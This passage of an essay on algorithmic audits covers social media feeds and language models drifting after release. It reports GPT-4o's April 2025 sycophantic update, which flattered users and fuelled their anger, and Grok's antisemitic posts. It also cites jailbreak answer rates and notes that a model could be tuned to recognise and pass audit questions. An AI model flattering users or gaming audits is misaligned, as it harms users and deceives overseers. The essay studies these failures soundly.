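| Flat Earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | −0.32* |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | −0.63* | −0.28 | 0.00* |

Across all topics, the search score moved from −0.46 to −0.42 and the recommendation score from −0.07 to −0.04. Neither change was significant, so the promised improvement did not appear.

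Most of the change in search results for vaccines came from neutral videos replacing debunking ones, whose share fell from 85% to 61%. In recommendations, however, the share of videos promoting the theory rose from 1% to 8%. Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new content explains most of the changes in both directions. COVID-19 had led to many new videos about vaccines, a single busy channel affected the flat Earth results, and some of the chemtrails results were about a new Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title.

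YouTube's algorithm may have improved between 2019 and 2021 while the supply of conspiracy videos grew, leaving users no better off. The audit cannot rule this out, because nobody outside YouTube could run the 2019 algorithm on the 2021 videos.

Differences in method add further doubt. The 2019 team ran each test once, with half as many videos, and did all its searches at the end. When the 2021 team relabelled some of the 2019 videos, its annotators agreed with one another more often than with the original labels. The significance tests assume independent observations, but the 201,404 search results the accounts collected contained only 942 different videos, so the evidence for the individual changes is weaker than it looks.

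The accounts' behaviour affected their recommendations far more than the two years between the audits did. After the accounts watched the debunking videos, their recommendation score fell from 0.01 to −0.27. An audit based on donated data could easily mistake the effect of a similar change in people's viewing habits for a change in the algorithm.

### TikTok after more than three years

Members of the same research group later repeated two audits of TikTok's main feed in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). They ran their accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older audit. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, but in 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Mosnar and colleagues ran some of their tests twice within a short time and got similar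 results, so chance variation is an unlikely explanation for the change.

Another possible explanation is that following seemed weak in 2025 because TikTok never took the accounts' follows into account. The accounts' records listed almost everything they had watched, but for most accounts they included no likes or follows. Likes and follows by ordinary users of the website were also missing, while those made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

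A second apparent change is also doubtful. Mosnar and colleagues report that the feeds of two accounts behaving identically were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in the older audit, and conclude that TikTok had started to show a wider range of videos. But the drop may come from how similarity was calculated, because their test of location also compared identical US accounts and found 25% to 38% similarity.

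Repeating the audits took nine person-months. One earlier team's code was incomplete and the other's was no longer online. One old script had the accounts look for videos of a sports event that was long over. TikTok had added live streams and many more advertisements, which made up about a quarter of the feed, and it banned 20 of the accounts during or after the audit. Every repair made the new test less like the old one, so any difference in the results was harder to interpret.

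### The Facebook experiment of 2020

Random assignment avoids many of these problems, as long as the platform does not change either feed during the experiment. Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and left others with the usual algorithmic one. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation, or at least did little harm.

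Around the election on 3 November, however, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithmic feed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news articles over the surrounding year. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Meta reversed the changes in March 2021.

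The algorithmic feed was the experiment's comparison group, so for more than half of its 91 days the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with a temporary product. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of the content in the chronological feed was untrustworthy, which puts the algorithmic feed's average at 5.9%. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the last 51 days, the ordinary algorithm's share was

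$$\frac{5.9\%}{(40+0.76\times 51)/91}\approx 6.8\%$$

On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm showed 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

The true correction could be larger or smaller. Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated violations as untrustworthy, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, so the two percentages measure slightly different things. The 24% also comes from comparing two periods, and the news changed between them. If the election brought a surge of false stories, the emergency changes reduced their share by more than 24% compared with what it would otherwise have been.

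The replies appear in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The original research team stood by its conclusions, saying that its results concerned the algorithm in use at the time and that its paper had acknowledged that a different algorithm might give different results. Readers could not learn from that general caveat that the algorithm under study changed halfway through. Meta said that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* adds that none of the original publications from Meta's academic collaborations explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

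### Switching a feed on and off

Removing an algorithm may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in summer 2023, without X's cooperation, for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid 4,965 US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

Among people using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised support for Republican policy priorities by 4.7 percentage points and negative views of Ukraine's president by 7.4. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, much as on Facebook. The algorithm had led new users to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following such accounts after it was switched off, so the chronological feed continued to show them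 those accounts' posts. The estimate for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, who had chosen an unusual setting and may differ from the typical user.

An earlier study found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 tilted towards the right, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm also promoted conservative content in 2023, after the company had changed owners. The two studies used different methods, so they cannot show whether the tilt grew or shrank. They also do not describe X today, because the code has changed considerably since 2023.

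### Before and after a known change

When a platform announces a change, researchers can compare the content the change targets with content it should not affect. Meta began reducing the visibility of news and politics on Facebook in 2021 and ended that policy in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40 US news organisations and 21 other pages, such as Walmart and the NFL, from 2016 to February 2025.

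Reactions to news posts, such as likes, fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. Relative to those pages, news therefore lost about 88% of its reactions. The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and Facebook had not lost users. Visits to some of the news organisations' own websites also stayed fairly stable, so a general loss of interest in news is an unlikely cause.

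This is strong evidence that the algorithm changed, although 88% probably overstates the effect of the change. When Facebook removes news from a feed, other posts fill the space, so the comparison pages may have gained from the same policy. The timing of individual drops is weaker evidence. Talaga and colleagues found 11 turning points in the data and 399 company announcements over the nine years, about one every eight days, so almost any turning point would fall close to an announcement. Reactions to news recovered after the policy ended, but the recovery seems to have begun around the November 2024 election, when interest in politics was high anyway.

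A similar comparison helped test accusations against TikTok. On 22 January 2026, a group of mainly American investors took over its US business, and users soon complained that the app was suppressing posts critical of President Trump. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) reports that the number of posts mentioning "trump" or "epstein" fell almost to zero on 25 January, but posts mentioning "recipe" and "oscar" fell just as sharply, and the numbers recovered within about a day. A server outage explains this pattern much better than political censorship.

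The data could not show what TikTok recommended to any particular user, and would have missed the suppression of a small number of posts. They also ended a week after the takeover, too early to show much about the new owners' plan to retrain the algorithm on Americans' data. TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm since the takeover. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, told NPR that outsiders could not check such statements, The Public's Radio reported.

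Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline from before the takeover in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. They ran 323 experiments with automated accounts, and an early version of the study reported a tilt towards Republican content. Researchers could run the same scripts on the retrained algorithm. But the videos on TikTok have changed since the 2024 elections, so researchers couldn't tell whether a different result came from the new algorithm or the new videos unless TikTok also kept the old algorithm running for some users.

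## Does an audit of a language model still hold a year later?

Language model providers often sell access to both a dated snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, and an alias, which is a name they can point to a newer version. When a researcher tried to retest four models after a year, three were no longer available in the same way and the fourth had changed, even though a snapshot, unlike a social media feed, seems to give auditors a system they can retest.

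### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

An early and much-quoted study covered only three months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. Some of their results were:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
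|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that most of these results showed a change in how the model answered rather than a loss of ability. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the code didn't run as delivered. With the marks removed, more of the code was correct than in March.

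The first version of the study asked only about prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". Their results suggest that neither version was testing for divisors.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the final version of the study, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But they drew these numbers at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A person who called every number of that kind composite and the rest prime would score about 84% without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this shortcut by using only products of two primes above 30. The March score of 84.0% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had an ability it could later lose,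 although Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers closely and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

Changes in a model's behavior can still invalidate an audit. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1% in June, so an auditor who had measured its political leanings in March could not have repeated the measurement in June. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes break products built on a model. Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. As many as 8.2% of the answers could have changed from right to wrong, with the other 4.0% changing from wrong to right.

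Chance explains only a small part of this. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the opinion questions differed between March and June, whereas asking the same version twice changed 2.8% of the answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. But OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so a customer who had asked for the March version would have kept getting it until OpenAI retired it. The study showed that an update can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but did not test whether a single snapshot stays the same.

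### One investment prompt, a year apart

Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit of a language model still holds a year later in *Auditing a Moving Target*. The prompt asked a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app, and reply with a decision and an amount in euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. The name signalled gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run used 25 calls for each of the 216 founder profiles, or 5,400 calls. Facchini made 248,400 calls over 13 months, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

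The September 2025 audit covered four models. A year later, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a snapshot dated April 2025, was still available under the same name, and OpenAI has since announced it will shut the snapshot down in January 2027.

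Facchini measured each disparity as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the amounts:

$$d=\frac{\text{average for group 1}-\text{average for group 2}}{s}$$

By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more than other founders, or 14% of its average investment. In 2026, the gap was 12,966 euros, or 11%. The table shows all nine disparities for GPT-4.1, comparing founders of each origin with white American founders and each country's universities with those in the US.

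| Disparity ($d$) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women compared with men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

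Because the 2025 and 2026 prompts were exactly the same, including the applicants' details, the differences must come from chance or from changes in what the provider served.

A joint test of all nine disparities makes chance an unlikely explanation for the changes ($p=0.005$), but it is harder to say which disparities changed. The 5,400 calls contain only 36 names, and a model may react oddly to a particular name, so Facchini's stricter tests treat the names rather than the calls as the sample. Running nine tests also gives nine chances of a false alarm. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest $p$-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The smallest, for French founders, rises from 0.015 to 0.131, and the one for elite universities rises from 0.084 to 0.585. None of the nine changes is statistically significant on its own after the correction.

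The elite premium may still have changed. The analysis by name could reliably detect only a change of 0.18 or more, and the observed change was 0.10. A test that treats every call as independent does find a decline, but its result is weaker evidence about founders with other names. A further test ruled out a change as large as 0.20. A reader of the 2025 audit would therefore still have been right about whether GPT-4.1 favours elite founders, but would probably have overestimated the premium by about a quarter if they relied on the exact figure.

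Almost all of the decline came from the premium for Harvard over the University of Utah, which fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. The premiums for Oxford and Tsinghua hardly changed. The five origin disparities all fell, but each is measured against white American names, so a single change in how the model treated those names could have lowered all five.

Eight of the nine disparities were closer to zero in 2026 than in 2025. If smaller differences are better, the snapshot had mostly improved, and the 2025 audit made it look worse than it was in 2026.

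### How much a model varies in five weeks

Facchini repeated the September 2026 runs five weeks later to see how much a model's results change over a short time. For GPT-4.1, the elite premium changed by 0.01, compared with 0.10 over the year. However, the disparities for Latinx founders and for women each changed about as much in five weeks as in the year before, so their changes over the year may be ordinary variation.

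| Model | Elite premium, September 2026 | Elite premium, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Claude's premium rose by more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's fell in a year, and this change did remain statistically significant after the strict correction. The share of Claude's answers that named exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. Facchini had not changed the code or the settings, but could not tell whether Anthropic had changed something or whether Claude's results always vary this much. Distinguishing between the two would take many repeat runs, and each model had only one.

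The premium of GPT-5.6 Sol halved between September and October, but the drop was not large enough to pass the strict test. The premium had already risen from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second half, so Facchini attributed the later drop to an unstable model rather than to drift. An auditor with a limit of 0.20 would have failed the model in September and passed it in October.

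These repeats weaken the case that GPT-4.1 changed because a year had gone by. Its own results were steady over five weeks, which supports a real change, but two runs could agree by chance. Monthly measurements would have made it easier to distinguish a lasting change from the usual variation.

### What happened when a successor took over

A company whose model is retired usually moves to the provider's next one, and may want to keep relying on the old audit. Facchini compared the four 2025 models with their successors. The gap in euros includes rejected founders, who are counted as receiving nothing.

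| Provider | $d$, original | $d$, successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

Every successor still favoured elite founders, but the nine disparities, tested jointly, differed from those of the original in all four pairs. Whether a successor looks better or worse can depend on the measure. Mistral's gap in euros shrank, but its $d$ more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's gap in euros nearly doubled while its $d$ fell slightly, although that pair's change in the elite premium was not statistically significant after correction.

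Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained statistically significant after correction across all the pairs. The premium also shifted from how much founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The gap between the two groups' funding rates rose from 0.07 to 0.33. Together with the overall funding rates, this implies that the old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 55% of the others, while the new one funded just over 90% and 57%. Among funded founders, however, the gap in the amount received fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

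Facchini measured both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair. The other three originals date from September 2025 and their successors from September 2026, so those comparisons mix the effect of the new model with anything else that changed during that year.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini names two kinds of change that providers make. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it serves that model, for example through new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In July 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog,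 but the model's responses did not mention it.

Either kind could explain the change in GPT-4.1. In 2025, Facchini's program did not record which version answered, and no billing record for that model survives, so the program's code is the only evidence of which model was used that year. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but no document reports such a change to GPT-4.1 on a particular date.

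A dated model name does not guarantee a single configuration either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request to one GPT-4.1 snapshot 11,600 times between March and May 2026. OpenAI's responses included a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 163 different codes, and the most common one appeared on only 8.4% of the responses, so a customer who uses this snapshot twice in one day may well reach two different configurations. A new code may reflect only different hardware, and they did not test whether the model's behaviour changed with it.

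Customers who use an alias should expect the product behind it to change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the alias that OpenAI provides for testing the GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT. The tests were simulated conversations in which the user showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. The paper compares its results from October 2025 with those an earlier project had obtained from the same alias in August. In August, harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. An alias for GPT-4o behaved much the same on both dates, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the change.

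This change was an improvement, so a negative audit finding from August would have been wrong by October. The comparison uses only 14 conversations per model at each date, graded by another language model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues state the resolution of their measurements, so a reader cannot tell how small a change they could have detected.

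Kirgis and colleagues also found that, on a single date, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour when a program called it as when a person used the ChatGPT website. Researchers usually test models through programs because it is cheaper, so their audits may not describe what the public sees even on the day of the test. Similarly, a medical model can work in one hospital and not in another. If researchers later checked the website, they could easily mistake this difference for drift.

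Some repeated tests have found little change. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tu and colleagues, who followed ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were less than 5%. According to Facchini, a 2025 study of 18 biases in managers' decisions found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers.

### A bias that outlasts its evidence

Facchini concludes that a bias can persist after the evidence for it is out of date. The preference for elite founders appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026 Facchini also tested six models on six pitches from different industries, and the preference held in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions coming from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that models share the preference because their developers train them on similar data, which would explain why it survives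 when one model replaces another. An audit, however, covers one model on one date, and the provider decides how long that model stays available.

How long an audit stays useful depends on what the auditor claimed and who controls the system. A bank that runs its own credit model knows when the model changes, but a company that rents a language model may not, even though it remains responsible for the decisions. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found no notice period that long in the documents of six companies. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but they gave three months in the two cases Facchini could check.

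The argument that audit findings expire is stronger than the argument that they persist. Facchini deliberately chose a preference that was large and common to all the models, so we can infer little from its survival about whether smaller biases last. In the same data, GPT-4.1's preference for French founders disappeared within a year, at least by the more lenient test. Facchini also worked out the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, and does not claim that a preference for elite universities is unfair.

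The single task is another serious limit, because an audit based on one pitch was only a rough guide to other pitches on the same day. For every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium in any industry was at least 1.6 times the smallest. GPT-4.1's premium in September 2025 was only about 1.3 times its premium a year later. The choice of pitch may therefore matter more than the passing of a year, although Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so some of the variation between pitches could come from changes during the run.

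### What providers disclose

A customer who wants to know whether an old evaluation still applies must first find out which version the provider evaluated. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about their models after release. The 29 questions covered subjects such as version names, retirement notices and safety reports. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

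| What the provider does | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can request | 5 |
| States which version each alias now points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of the companies publish safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the results came from the model they are using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 lists the tested models as "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but does not specify whether the snapshot customers can request, dated 7 August 2025, was the version tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

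Anthropic came closest to evaluating the same model it released. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures do not describe the released model.

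A low score means outsiders can verify little. It does not show that a company changed its models in secret or tested them badly. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence for each score. Meta's service was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what they could confirm.

Outsiders may also lack permission to run their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against competing products that could plausibly cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests in the public interest and rules on which changes a provider must disclose.

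### Matching a served model to its evaluation

In ordinary software, auditors solve this problem with a content hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Facchini used one to show that the 2025 and 2026 prompts were the same. If a provider published hashes of both the model it had evaluated and the model it was now serving, anyone could compare them.

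At least one company already does something similar. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps older versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later return to exactly the same files.

The hash has to cover everything that shapes the answers, because a hash of the weights alone would miss a new safety filter or a new system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation). Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can affect the model's behaviour. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision.

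For a closed model there is a further difficulty, because customers never see the files and cannot compute the hash themselves. A provider could publish the right hash and serve a different model. One answer is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator should not be able to alter unnoticed. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how this could work:

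1. The sealed environment loads the model and the audit, computes a hash of each, and runs the audit.
2. It publishes a signed statement that ties the two hashes to the result.
3. When the model later goes into service, the environment checks that its hash matches the one in the statement, and stops if it does not.
4. Each user can then receive signed evidence that links the prompt and the response to the audited model and its result.

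*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of check was one to four years away, and noted doubts about whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. The provider would also have to cooperate. Without its help, outsiders can only send the same questions at intervals and look for changes in the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who recognised those questions could adjust a new version to answer them as the old one did.

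A hash is also stricter than an auditor needs, because it changes whether the provider corrects a harmless software error or removes a safety filter. GPT-4.1's 163 codes also suggest that a large provider may run many configurations at once. Somebody would still have to decide which differences matter, or test each configuration. An organisation can avoid much of this by running a model with openly available weights on its own computers, where it can compute the hash itself and decide when to change anything.

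## How have language models gone wrong after passing their release tests?

A language model's answers depend on its weights, its instructions, the servers that run it and the conversations people have with it. Since 2025, problems with each have surfaced in models that had passed their release tests. The public knows about these problems mostly from the companies' own accounts, which are often frank but which outsiders can only partly check.

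### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT to a version that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

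OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

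A small change in how training signals are weighted can change which answer training favours. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal has 40% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.68 overall and the flattering one 0.66. At 45%, the candid answer scores 0.665 and the flattering one 0.68, so training favours the flattering answer.

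The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, personality and safety, and in a small trial with real users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time but had not made a test for it part of the release process. It released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

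That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to flatter users could therefore do well in both training and the trial. A larger trial of the same kind would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong with the update. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model; the restoration took about a day. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if its metrics were good. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce small updates in future.

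The new version was already sycophantic when OpenAI approved it, a fault the approval process missed. Users experienced the update as drift because the product they relied on had changed.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update late the previous evening had accidentally added an old set of instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off on X.

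xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and identified three lines. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to produce more of it.

The company said it tests each new model by itself and then again inside the chatbot, with the chatbot's instructions. Those tests had covered different instructions from those in use on 8 July. Even a repeat test might have missed the problem if it used only neutral questions, since much of the bad behaviour depended on what other people had already written in the thread.

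The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. PolitiFact reports that a few days earlier, xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI removed that line on the night it switched the chatbot off. xAI could have removed it as a precaution, but the company's statement about the old code doesn't show how much the deliberate change contributed.

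xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and added checks before release. It had already tightened its rules once that year. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company then promised that employees would not be able to change the prompt without a review. A review of that kind would not necessarily catch instructions that arrive through a change to other software.

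### Faults on Claude's servers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The other two disrupted the step in which a server picks the next piece of text, and one of them could put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question.

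At first, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. Then Anthropic changed how it spread work across its servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one request misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18%. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes company notices that date one Sonnet 4 fault from 5 August to 4 September, with its effect growing from 29 August.

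Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it started to investigate only when complaints increased late in the month. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) highlights how difficult it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware. The bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

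A test can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If a healthy model answers a share $s$ of test questions correctly, the fault affects a share $a$ of requests, and it spoils a share $h$ of the correct answers among those, the expected drop in the score is

$$\Delta=s\,a\,h$$

Suppose that $s$ is 80% and $h$ is 25%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the score falls by 0.16 percentage points. With 16% affected, it falls by 3.2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move the score by about 2.5 points in either direction, so the drop would have stood out only if somebody had run the test during the worst hour.

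Anthropic fixed the faults and said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers that customers use. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality to cope with high demand. Outsiders could not check this denial, but the faults the company described are enough to explain the kinds of problem users reported.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

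A similar problem came up the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. Customers who called the models directly did not have these problems.

- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they said they preferred better answers.
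- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the deletion happened again at every later turn, and the model increasingly lost the record of why it was doing what it did. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April, a new instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

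The programming error went unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Many staff were using internal versions of Claude Code, and two unrelated experiments made the error hard to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and its full context, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review may therefore catch more such errors as models improve, though this is a single example.

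Anthropic had promised better tests after the 2025 faults, but early complaints again looked like normal variation. The company has since said that more of its staff will use the public version, and that it will test every change in instructions on each model and release risky changes gradually.

### Safeguards in long conversations

People can also expose a weakness by using a model in a new way. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer the safeguards were meant to prevent.

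In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If they were also having longer conversations about personal matters, this was a covariate shift towards inputs that the model handled worse. The model may well have had this weakness since release.

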